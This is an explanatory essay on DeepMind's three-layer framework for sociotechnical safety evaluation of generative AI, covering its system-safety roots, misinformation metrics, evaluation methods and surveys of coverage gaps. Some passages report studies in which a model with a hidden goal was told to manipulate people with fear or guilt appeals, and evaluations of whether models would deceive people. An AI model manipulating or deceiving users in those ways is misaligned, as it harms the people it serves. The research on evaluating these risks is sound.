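# Google DeepMind's three-layer framework for evaluating the safety of generative AI

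## The three layers and the reasoning behind them

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (October 2023), Laura Weidinger, Maribeth Rauh and eleven colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a three-layer framework for judging whether a generative AI system is safe. Their central claim is that testing the system alone cannot establish this. Evaluators also have to study the people who use it and the society it enters. The researchers call this approach "sociotechnical" because people, institutions and technology form one system, and the interactions among them determine whether harm occurs.

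A generative AI system produces new content, such as an essay or a picture, rather than analysing existing content. Modality is the form of the input or output, which can be text, image, audio or video. Weidinger and colleagues use "AI system" to mean the model, any later adjustments that adapt it to particular purposes, and any filters that screen what users type or what the model returns. The definition excludes the finished product and its users.

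Safety evaluation means measuring a system's risks of harm, or harm it has already caused, and judging the result against a standard. Some of this work is open-ended probing. In a directed evaluation, the evaluators first choose a target, such as bias. They then operationalise it, which means turning the broad idea into something they can observe, such as how often an image generator draws a nurse as a woman. Finally, they take the measurement and decide whether the result is acceptable. That decision is a value judgement about how much stereotyping is too much.

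Benchmarks and red teaming are two very common evaluation methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known correct or desired answers, so developers can score a system again after every change. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. Both methods usually test the system by itself. Weidinger and colleagues consider such tests necessary but insufficient.

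### The argument from safety engineering

The reasoning behind the three layers comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much to develop. In an older approach, which developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings, engineers assess how each component can fail and treat the sum of those assessments as an assessment of the whole system. Leveson objects that a system can fail even when every part works as it should.

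One of Leveson's examples in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, as expected. The software treated the signals as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and switched off the descent engines too early, so the lander crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented it.

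People and organisations are parts of a system too. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson examines the crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot typed R into the flight computer, meaning a radio beacon named Rozo. In the computer's database R stood for another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations, including that the crew skipped a check in their hurry, that the navigation charts and the computer used different codes for the same beacon, that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate codes, and that no worldwide standard covered such databases. An investigator who stopped at the first explanation would have blamed the crew and left the other problems in place. The explanations concern the device, the person using it, and the institutions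 around both, which roughly correspond to DeepMind's three layers.

Weidinger and colleagues take from this tradition the principle that context determines whether a capability causes harm. Applying a principle from spacecraft safety to chatbots needs some defence, and other researchers have supplied part of it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark score for fairness, safety or alignment describes a component, so good scores are necessary but do not establish that the whole system is safe. They extend this argument to the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. In their view, such a model combines many components, inputs and human decisions, even though it might look like a single part with nothing to interact with.

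Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of software that predicts criminal activity, an older kind of AI. Even if developers adjust the model until it passes a fairness metric, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there, and those arrest records can then be used to train the next model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) tested the method more directly by applying System Theoretic Process Analysis, an established hazard analysis from system safety, to the building and running of AI systems, and found potential sources of harm. The paper also provides a guideline for using the analysis on AI, because AI systems are opaque, their capabilities are uncertain and their outputs are complex.

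The analogy is weaker where the argument relies on parts that "work". The lander's software had a written requirement, so engineers could establish that it did what it should. Leveson says that without requirements, stated or assumed, nothing can count as a failure. A general-purpose chatbot has no settled application, and much of its output has no requirement to be checked against. An invented fact is a fault in a news service but may be what the user wants from a tool for writing fiction. This arguably supports DeepMind's conclusion, though, since the requirement only appears once somebody puts the system to a use. The analogy also fits slow harms badly. Leveson defines an accident as an event with an unplanned and unacceptable loss, and there is no such event to investigate when the variety of what people write gradually declines.

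The biggest difference is the remedy. Leveson's method is to identify the hazards, the states a system must never be in, and then design them out or set constraints and make someone responsible for enforcing them. Dobbe applies this to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that its automated system could not identify a truck in that position. Dobbe concludes that designers should prevent these long periods of inattention, and either fix the vision system or restrict it to situations where its errors are not dangerous.

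Weidinger and colleagues took from system safety the idea that testing the model alone is not enough, and they combined it with a programme of measurement. They insist that the measurements must inform fixes and decisions. Still, system safety supports that idea much better than it supports the claim that testing at more layers would solve the problem.

### What each layer covers

The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, apart from real use. Evaluators can measure how often a model reproduces a stereotype in pictures or states something false, and how far its performance drops in languages other than English. They can search the training data for private information. They can also examine the safety filters, which sometimes cause harm themselves, for example when a filter against toxic language removes a disproportionate amount of content from particular groups.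 This layer also includes measuring the energy a model uses to produce an answer, as an early sign of environmental harm.

These tests are comparatively quick to repeat, and developers run them throughout a model's development. They give an indication of harm, but developers can't tell from a count of false statements, for example, whether anyone read, believed or acted on them.

The human interaction layer covers what happens to people, and between people and the system, at the point of use. Over-reliance, for example, cannot be found in the system's outputs, because two people can receive the same wrong answer and only one of them may check it. Researchers can study this in controlled experiments or by observing real settings such as hospitals and police units, where people often use systems in ways the designers did not intend. They can also test whether the system works equally well for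 different groups, and measure how well a person and the system perform together, for instance on a programming task. Some effects need long observation. Weidinger and colleagues mention the hypothesis that heavy use of technology deepens loneliness, an effect that might appear only between sessions. The layer also covers the workers who label a model's harmful outputs and may suffer from seeing them.

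Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and small studies can easily miss small effects. Participants are often unrepresentative. Studies of users also reveal little about how a system affects people who never use it.

The systemic impact layer concerns institutions, society, the economy and the natural environment. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of knowledge and creative work growing more alike when many people depend on the same few systems, an effect researchers call "algorithmic monocultures". Each writer who asks a chatbot for a plot may get a good one, so no single output is at fault. The loss of variety becomes visible only when somebody compares the work of many writers, which makes this example the framework's closest counterpart to Leveson's lander.

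Other subjects at this layer include jobs, trust in the media and the water that data centres draw from nearby sources. The "system" can be small, so an AI tool's effect on the care that one clinic provides also counts. Many things change at once in societies and economies, so it is hard to prove that one technology caused a particular change. Direct evidence may also arrive only after release, too late to influence the design. Forecasts can fill some of that gap, as can studies of comparable earlier technologies, but both require more assumptions.

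### How the layers fit together

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), the company's short public summary, draws the layers as concentric circles, with capability in the middle and an arrow marked "context" pointing outwards. The layers differ in what evaluators examine. Weidinger and Isaac do not intend the circles as a ranking or a sequence, and evaluators can start on one layer before finishing another. For example, economists can study the effects of a comparable technology, and psychologists can study why people trust machines, while the developers are still choosing their training data.

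The same broad risk can appear at all three layers, and the boundaries between them are gradual. For example, the same red-teaming session can measure capability, if the evaluators record what the system can be made to produce, or human interaction, if they record how much effort the attacker needed.

The layers also affect one another, in both directions. Uneven performance for different groups of users may be the first sign of an unequal effect on society. In the other direction, society shapes the opinions and backgrounds of the human annotators who help developers adapt models, and these influence how the models behave. People may also trust a system more once their friends and colleagues all use it. A finding can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change, although Weidinger and colleagues do not state this explicitly. For example, a study of over-reliance among a system's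 first users may be a poor guide to its users two years later.

Weidinger and colleagues ask evaluators to integrate the results from all the layers into what they call a comprehensive evaluation, but they give no rule for doing this when the results conflict. Suppose a new version of an assistant makes fewer factual errors than the old one, so its users stop checking its answers. Capability has improved, but over-reliance has got worse. Whether the new version is safer depends on how often the remaining errors now go unnoticed, how serious they are, and how much weight each finding deserves.

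The authors caution that collapsing many tests into a single score can hide a faulty test or poor performance for one group. They want the standard of "safe enough" to come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected, and they expect it to vary with the application. This leaves open how the people setting the standard should weigh one kind of harm against another.

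There are decent reasons for stopping there. A formula would hide a choice of values inside arithmetic, and Leveson doesn't provide one either. Her book gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is at a platform but must also open anywhere in an emergency. She treats resolving such conflicts as part of engineering each system. But the engineers have to resolve the conflict before the train runs, and whoever decides whether to release an AI system is in the same position. That person can learn from the framework what evidence to gather, but rather little about what to do when some of the evidence supports release and some doesn't.

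### Two other proposals from 2023

Other researchers were drawing similar lines in the same year. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, a group of some thirty people from companies, universities and civil society, use two divisions where DeepMind has three. On one side is the base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application. On the other is the system among people and in society. They list seven kinds of impact that evaluators can examine in a base system:

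- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- uneven performance
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of preparing data and moderating content

Five more concern society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Each item on the first list connects to at least one of these five.

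The two schemes agree on the main point, and a later version of the Solaiman paper cites DeepMind's framework as related work. Solaiman and colleagues place each category of impact on one of two sides and draw links between them, whereas Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluation methods, so a single risk can be examined at all three layers. The DeepMind scheme also has a separate layer for the individual user. The two-part scheme would most naturally put over-reliance under trustworthiness and autonomy, on the same side as effects on whole economies, although an experiment with forty volunteers and a study of a labour market have little in common as research. The lists of Solaiman and colleagues are more concrete about what to look for, though. They also usefully qualify the principle that harm depends on context, because tests of a base system can find patterns that would be unacceptable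 in any context.

A second qualification comes from within DeepMind. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in May 2023, five months before the three-layer framework, and two of them, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, worked on both. They focus on harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and propose two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, deceive people or help to build a weapon. Alignment evaluations test whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully.

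Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a domain that seems harmless. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. They still account for context, but they assume the worst case instead of measuring the actual one. This partly resembles system safety, because Leveson's definition of a hazard, which Dobbe quotes, also refers to worst-case conditions in the environment. The approach suits catastrophic risks because developers don't have to wait for a study of users before holding back a model that can help to build a biological weapon. It also provides the kind of decision rule that the three-layer framework lacks. It would be far too broad for stereotyping or over-reliance, since almost any capable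 system can do some harm if one assumes the worst about its use.

Proponents of concentrating on the model concede that this leaves a gap. Shevlane and colleagues leave out "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how a system interacts with social, political and economic forces, because evaluating a model reveals less about them. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, the company's announcement of the work, Shevlane (2023) wrote that some risks "could slip through the net" for this reason, and called for other methods of risk assessment alongside model evaluation. The systemic impact layer is an attempt to provide such methods.

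## Evaluating one risk at all three layers

To apply the framework, evaluators pick a harm, split it into narrower concepts, choose a measure for each layer and a way to obtain it, check that the measure is valid, and judge the result. Weidinger and colleagues describe these steps in general terms, then apply them to misinformation as an example.

### From a broad harm to a measurement

A harm has different observable signs at each layer, so Weidinger and colleagues recommend defining separate measures of it for all three. For example, to evaluate the risk that a model spreads dangerous information, evaluators can test at the capability layer whether it produces harmful biological details. At the human interaction layer, they can measure how hard it is for people to use such details maliciously. At the systemic impact layer, they can model how a biohazard made with that information might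 spread.

It helps to have an intermediate concept between the harm and the measure. Factuality, for instance, is narrower than misinformation but broader than any single test of it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, object that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad idea to a test. They propose four levels, borrowed from the social sciences: the broad concept, an explicit definition, the measuring instrument, and the measurements it yields. Separating the definition from the instrument also lets more people take part, such as a doctor who can dispute what counts as harmful medical advice without knowing how the test software works.

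A measure also has to be valid. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish internal validity, which is whether a test captures the thing it is supposed to measure, from external validity, which is whether the result holds in new situations. (Many researchers call the former "construct validity" and keep "internal validity" for whether an experiment has isolated cause and effect.)

Their example of a failure of internal validity is a test of harmful stereotyping in language models that measured stereotyping by the association of certain pairs of words. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues showed in 2021 that some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". A model that links Norwegians with salmon would look more prejudiced on this test, and a developer could improve the score by weakening such links while leaving the insulting ones alone. Fixing the list of pairs would not establish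 external validity, because a model that passes might still use stereotypes when it writes a job reference or writes in another language.

Weidinger and colleagues recommend basing the definition on research or expert examples, inviting people with different perspectives to criticise it, and documenting what the test leaves out. Evaluators can also compare several tests of the same concept. If the results disagree, at least one test is probably measuring something else.

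### Misinformation as a worked example

The misinformation case is a design that Weidinger and colleagues assembled from existing research. They did not carry out the evaluation.

At the capability layer, Google DeepMind suggests measuring the factuality, credibility and social relevance of outputs. Automated factuality tests compare a model's statements with a reference such as Wikipedia. Human annotators can check whether a source supports each statement, but this does not establish that the source is reliable. Facts can also be disputed or change quickly, as they did with Covid-19, so the tests go out of date.

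False output does not always mislead people. Few would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, for example. Evaluators can estimate credibility by measuring how closely generated images or audio resemble real ones, but some automatic scores of this resemblance match human judgement poorly. Social relevance is even harder to quantify. A fake video of a protest may do more damage shortly before an election. The authors suggest that fact-checkers and journalists draw up criteria for social relevance, which could include the subject of the content and the emotions it provokes.

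The human interaction layer covers deception and persuasion. Experimenters can test whether people recognise synthetic or false content, and whether seeing it changes their beliefs or behaviour. They also need to test whether people still believe true information, because people can be misled into rejecting real evidence. Earlier research found that warning labels can also distort beliefs, because labelling some content as fake can make unlabelled content seem more accurate. Psychologists call this the "implied truth effect".

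At the systemic impact layer, the measures are public trust in media and the prevalence of synthetic content. Researchers could track trust across a population, as others have done for social media. For prevalence, "Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" points to an earlier study that measured how much fake news Americans consumed on phones, computers and television. Another study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different access to a generative AI system. Counting synthetic content requires a way to recognise it, such as a watermark, but cropping or resizing an image can defeat a watermark.

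An invented calculation illustrates how the first two layers combine. Suppose that a model gives false answers 4% of the time in two different products. Users of one product check most answers and believe only 10% of the false ones. Users of the other believe 60%. For every 10,000 answers:

- 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 40 answers mislead someone
- 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 240 answers mislead someone

Both products give false answers 4% of the time in a capability test. To bring the second product down to 40, the developers would have to cut that rate to about 0.67% or get its users to check more. The last step is to judge whether each product's number is acceptable for its use.

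The calculation misses most of what matters to society. It gives the same total for 240 unrelated errors about film trivia as for 240 repetitions of one false claim about an election. It leaves out anyone who hears the claim second-hand. It also counts users' wariness only as a benefit, although wary users may be rejecting true answers too.

### Methods and their weaknesses

Weidinger and colleagues group the available methods by layer and discuss the limits of each.

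| Layer | Method | What evaluators do | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Human annotation | Ask people to rate outputs against set criteria | Slow and costly; raters are often unrepresentative; combining ratings can hide minority views |
| Capability | Benchmarks | Score the system on fixed tasks | Narrow; the answers may be in the training data; two tests of one concept can disagree |
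| Capability | Adversarial testing | Try to provoke harmful output | Depends on the testers' skill and imagination; new failures typically emerge after release |
| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments | Vary one condition and compare groups of people | Artificial settings; small studies miss small effects |
| Human interaction | User research | Observe, interview or survey people using a particular product | Findings often do not apply to other products |
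| Human interaction | Monitoring | Study records of real use | Rarely isolates causes |
| Systemic impact | Pilots and staged release | Introduce the system in one hospital or firm and follow the effects | Local findings may not generalise; wide adoption can cancel out an effect |
| Systemic impact | Impact assessments | Assess likely effects in advance, or track indicators afterwards | Causes are hard to prove; evidence of actual effects comes late |
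| Systemic impact | Forecasts and simulations | Match AI capabilities against the tasks in a job, for example | Results depend heavily on assumptions |

*STAR* (2024) addresses some of these weaknesses with a DeepMind red-teaming method that generates each tester's instructions from a set of parameters, so organisers can direct testers to neglected areas at no extra cost. The method also matches annotators to the material by expertise and demographic group, and adds an arbitration step that uses the annotators' reasoning. This makes testing less dependent on what testers happen to think of, but the method still tests only outputs.

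Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, argue that tests of single replies miss harms that build up over a conversation. Each message from an AI companion may be harmless, but the repeated pattern can make a lonely user dependent. Other behaviour appears only after several exchanges. They want evaluators to design scenarios around people's reasons for using a system, and to trace how a particular model behaviour affects the person. They compare chat logs, controlled studies and simulated users as sources of evidence. Logs show authentic use but are private and often proprietary, and controlled studies are better at establishing causes.

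### Testing whether context changes the verdict

If Weidinger and colleagues are right, studies with people should sometimes contradict tests of the model alone. Governments worry that AI could help untrained people make a biological weapon, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) checked this prediction for that risk in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Capability tests had given cause for concern because leading models outperformed experts on questions about biology and laboratory procedures.

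The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave them access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

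The AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The forecasts implied a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that range. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and much stronger models have appeared since. A developer following the worst-case rule that Shevlane and colleagues proposed would have little reason to be less cautious.

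People's difficulties in using AI have the opposite implication for medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of symptoms and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care was needed. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people using the models. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care.

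The transcripts suggest how the knowledge was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or slightly more, but they also made wrong suggestions, and users were not good at picking out the right ones. Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024 and say it is unclear whether better models would close the gap.

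In both trials, people benefited much less from the models than the capability tests suggested. That is reassuring when the user wants to make a weapon but worrying when the user is ill, so evaluators cannot correct capability scores by reducing them all by a standard amount.

DeepMind has since studied manipulation in a similar way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), with Weidinger as a senior author, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of swaying them. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, while in another they gave it only the goal. A control group read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model.

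On public policy, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%. Both versions of the model changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. An evaluator who only counted manipulative tactics would have judged the instructed version far more dangerous. Effects also varied by subject, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries showed a significant difference. One limitation is that the experiments count any change of belief, including change produced by a reasonable argument.

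### Attributing a change in society to AI

Call centres are an obvious place to look for effects on employment, since chatbots do much the same work. The number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such declines in records going back to 2009. The company writes that the decline "coincided with the rise of AI chatbots".

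Revelio Labs has better evidence than the timing alone. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office work. After the launch of ChatGPT, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. This makes a general economic slump an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as older kinds of automation or customers' growing preference for self-service websites.

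Employment trends also differ between countries. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that outsourcing employment in the Philippines is still growing, with about 1.9 million workers in 2025, although that figure covers more than call centres. AI may even be contributing to growth in such places. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when AI reduces language barriers. If so, AI could remove jobs in one country and move others abroad, and neither effect would be visible in the worldwide total.

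A developer also cannot tell from these figures what its own model contributed, because they concern chatbots in general. Weidinger and colleagues suggest looking for natural experiments, such as a policy change that affects who adopts a technology. These can provide stronger evidence about causes, but they are not available for every question and require assumptions of their own.

### Cost, speed and artificial settings

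Weidinger and colleagues accept that studies with people involve a "realism trade-off" between expense and accuracy, and recommend a mixture of methods. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest more specifically that once an experiment has established that a model's behaviour affects people, developers can test for that behaviour alone, cheaply and often. The manipulation experiments show the risk of this approach, since counting manipulative tactics is a cheap test of this kind and did not consistently predict their effect. Developers therefore need a human study before relying on such a test, and perhaps another for each new country or subject area.

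Evaluators could also save resources by simulating users. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

It is harder to answer the objection that human studies are too slow to keep up with new models. During the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, two of the three companies released new models. Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024 and published in February 2026. Some findings will probably still apply to newer models. Patients who don't know which symptoms matter will leave some out whatever system they use, though a newer system might ask better questions. Human studies can also be faster than these. DeepMind had some of its manipulation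 results ready for Gemini 3 Pro's model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests.

The settings are artificial partly because deliberately causing real harm would be indefensible. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, supplements and charities in their experiments, and participants risked no more than a small bonus. Bean and colleagues used written cases, which could not reproduce the stress of being ill. They propose moving to more realistic tests once systems succeed in the artificial ones. Monitoring after release can provide some of the missing realism, but it gives weaker evidence about causes.

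Protecting participants can also make a study's sample less representative. The experiments in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. This precaution is sensible, but it may exclude some of the people who are easiest to manipulate. In a 2024 talk, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems*, Weidinger listed representativeness and consent among the open problems for studies of users.

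## Finding which risks have no tests

Weidinger and colleagues collected as many existing safety evaluations as they could and sorted each one by the harm it concerns, the modality of the output it tests, and its layer. To categorize the harms, they merged earlier lists of AI risks into six areas.

| Harm area | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Misrepresenting groups of people, or producing hateful or abusive content | Asked for a house of worship, an image generator draws only Christian churches |
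| Misinformation | Producing or spreading inaccurate or misleading information | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon fools news outlets, and share prices briefly fall |
| Information and safety | Leaking, inferring or producing private or hazardous information | A model reproduces private images from its training data |
| Malicious use | Making deliberate harm cheaper or easier | People produce deepfake images cheaply and in large numbers |
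| Human autonomy and integrity | Weakening people's control over their own decisions | A chatbot gains someone's trust and nudges them into unsafe behaviour |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Increasing inequality, or damaging employment, innovation or the environment | Companies underpay the workers who label training data |

An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a metric, or a single use of a method, such as red teaming one system or running an experiment with its users. It counted only if somebody had applied it to a generative AI system and published the results. For example, a dataset for detecting religious hate speech on YouTube did not count because nobody had yet used it on a video generator.

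### The two DeepMind surveys

According to Weidinger and Isaac, 85.6% of the evaluations in the 2023 survey were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic impact layer. They call this shortage of evaluations beyond the model the "context gap". They also describe a "multimodal gap", because 75% of the evaluations tested text output, while four tested audio and none tested video. Finally, there was a "coverage gap", since some harm areas had very few evaluations of any kind.

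Even the risks with many tests were covered narrowly. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, 60 covered only text, and 17% measured associations between binary gender and occupation. Several discrimination tests covered only binary gender or skin colour, and missed prejudice about age, disability, religion, nationality or social class.

Weidinger and colleagues think most evaluations covered text partly because text generators became popular first. They found no principled reason to expect less harm from other modalities. Speech generators may well work better for some accents than for others, as speech recognizers do, but no tool existed to test this. Some harms also depend on how modalities combine. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a picture of a skunk but may be harassment under a picture of a group of people. An evaluator who checked the words and the picture separately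 could miss the insult.

Most of the same researchers repeated the review more systematically in a peer-reviewed paper, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found all three gaps.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers found evaluations | The authors and reviewers listed those they knew | They searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites, model documentation and citations, and invited submissions |
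| Period | Up to 10 October 2023 | January 2018 to 15 December 2023 |
| Evaluations of representation harms | 83 | 95 |
| Share of these on binary gender and occupation | 17% | 23% |
| Audio evaluations | 4 | 4 |
| Video evaluations | 0 | 0 |
| Harm areas with especially few evaluations | Information and safety; human autonomy and integrity; socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use; human autonomy and integrity; socioeconomic and environmental |

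Malicious use replaced information and safety harms as one of the least-covered areas. The two surveys ended about two months apart, so this probably reflects the new search and classification more than any change in the field. The two areas also overlap, since instructions for making a weapon are hazardous information and help people who intend harm.

Rauh and colleagues add that evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were more common for some harms, including lost autonomy and socioeconomic damage. They suspect convenience also explains some of the context gap. AI developers know automated benchmarks well. Outsiders can query a company's model but usually cannot inspect its training data or filters.

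### What the counts can show

An empty cell in such a survey is more informative than a full one. If researchers search carefully and find no test of bias in generated speech, a developer who wants to run one will probably have to build it. But nearly a quarter of the 95 evaluations of representation harms measure the same association, so the high count doesn't mean good coverage. Rauh and colleagues also didn't check the quality of the evaluations, so a badly designed benchmark counts as much as a careful experiment.

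An empty cell shows only that the researchers found no test. The 2024 search covered publications in English, and neither survey could include tests that companies ran but never published. The inclusion rule also left out methods, such as those for studying public trust, until someone applied them to generative AI, which makes the upper layers look emptier than the available methods would suggest. Rauh and colleagues therefore argue that closing the context gap mainly requires adopting established methods from other disciplines, along with the money and staff to use them.

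The percentages also depend heavily on what researchers decide to count. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 257 papers and collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs, with some measures in more than one category. The last figure is far above DeepMind's 9.1%, but it does not show that the gap was closing, because the review's main search ended in August 2023. The review also covered older kinds of AI, counted every measure in a paper separately and included 84 measures of trust, 81 of which concerned interaction with users.

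There is also no correct share of evaluations for each layer. Developers can write ten benchmarks in the time it takes to run one long study of users, and a good study of a labour market may tell us about many chatbots. A field with excellent evidence at all three layers might therefore still have mostly capability tests. For several harms, the researchers found hardly any studies of users or society, which is stronger evidence of a context gap than each layer's share.

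### Quick remedies and how they fail

Until better evaluations are developed, both DeepMind papers suggest three shortcuts: reusing existing tests, turning other modalities into text, and having AI models do the testing.

Reusing a test saves time and makes results easier to compare, but the test may not suit its new purpose. The clearest example is Winogender, which Rachel Rudinger and colleagues published in 2018 to study coreference resolution, or working out which person a pronoun refers to. In the invented sentence "The engineer told the receptionist that she would finish the repair," the pronoun refers to the engineer. A system that has learned gender stereotypes might choose the receptionist, yet answer correctly when "she" is changed to "he".

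For that task, it was reasonable to look only at gender and occupation. Developers of large language models then adopted Winogender and a similar benchmark, WinoBias, as general tests of social bias. The same idea inspired OpenAI's checks of its image generator DALL-E 2. Other researchers later built tests for images from scratch, and they too measured bias by the association of gender with occupation. A model could do well on all of these tests and still demean old people or religious minorities.

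Tests can also fail when the setting changes. Developers usually train hate-speech classifiers on conversations between people, such as those on social media, but hateful content may take other forms when someone talks to a chatbot. Rauh and colleagues recommend checking where a test came from and how its original purpose differs from the new one. They consider it safer to model a new test on an old one than to apply the old one unchanged.

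The second shortcut is transcription. Evaluators can use software to convert speech to text or caption images, then run their text tests on the result. They can also split a video into still images. But a transcript may lose sarcasm, and evaluators cannot tell from it whether a generated voice imitates a real person without permission. The conversion software can also add errors. If a captioning model tends to describe anyone on a motorcycle as a man, evaluators who rely on its captions will mismeasure the gender bias in the pictures.

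A language model can write prompts that try to provoke harmful output, or judge whether an answer is harmful. This is fast, adapts easily to new risks, and spares human raters from disturbing material. But the results can be hard to reproduce because companies update their models and the same model can respond differently each time. The model may also overlook the same harms as the system it is testing, especially if both derive from the same base model.

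In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate chatbots' replies in mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. The model's ratings exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled ratings. They differed mostly where the expert had inferred an unstated meaning, which matters when a teenager may be hinting at self-harm.

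All three shortcuts produce more capability tests. These can help cover neglected modalities and some neglected harms, but they do not narrow the context gap.

### Whether the gaps persist

At least one of the 2023 findings is out of date. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) presents a safety benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, and cites SafeSora, a 2024 dataset of human preferences about generated video. There are also many more tests of AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or running code. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found 40 safety benchmarks for agents published between April 2023 and March 2026, only two of them from 2023. They warn that benchmarks often test risks less deeply than the number of risks covered suggests.

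There are also more studies of users, including the trials on biology, medical advice and manipulation described above. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that safety evaluations with human participants typically use them to rate a model's outputs, and argues that evaluators learn nothing from this about how the model changes what those people can do.

None of the later surveys sorts evaluations by DeepMind's three layers, so there is no current figure to compare with the 85.6%. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. They found that 68% tested single-turn exchanges rather than the longer conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues want evaluators to study. They also found that 89% used fixed data and 81% covered only risks that the designers had defined in advance. Just two benchmarks looked for entirely unforeseen problems.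 Pass-or-fail rates, which treat mild and grave failures alike, were the main or only measure in 79%. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. They reviewed only benchmarks, so their figures cannot show how common studies of users have become.

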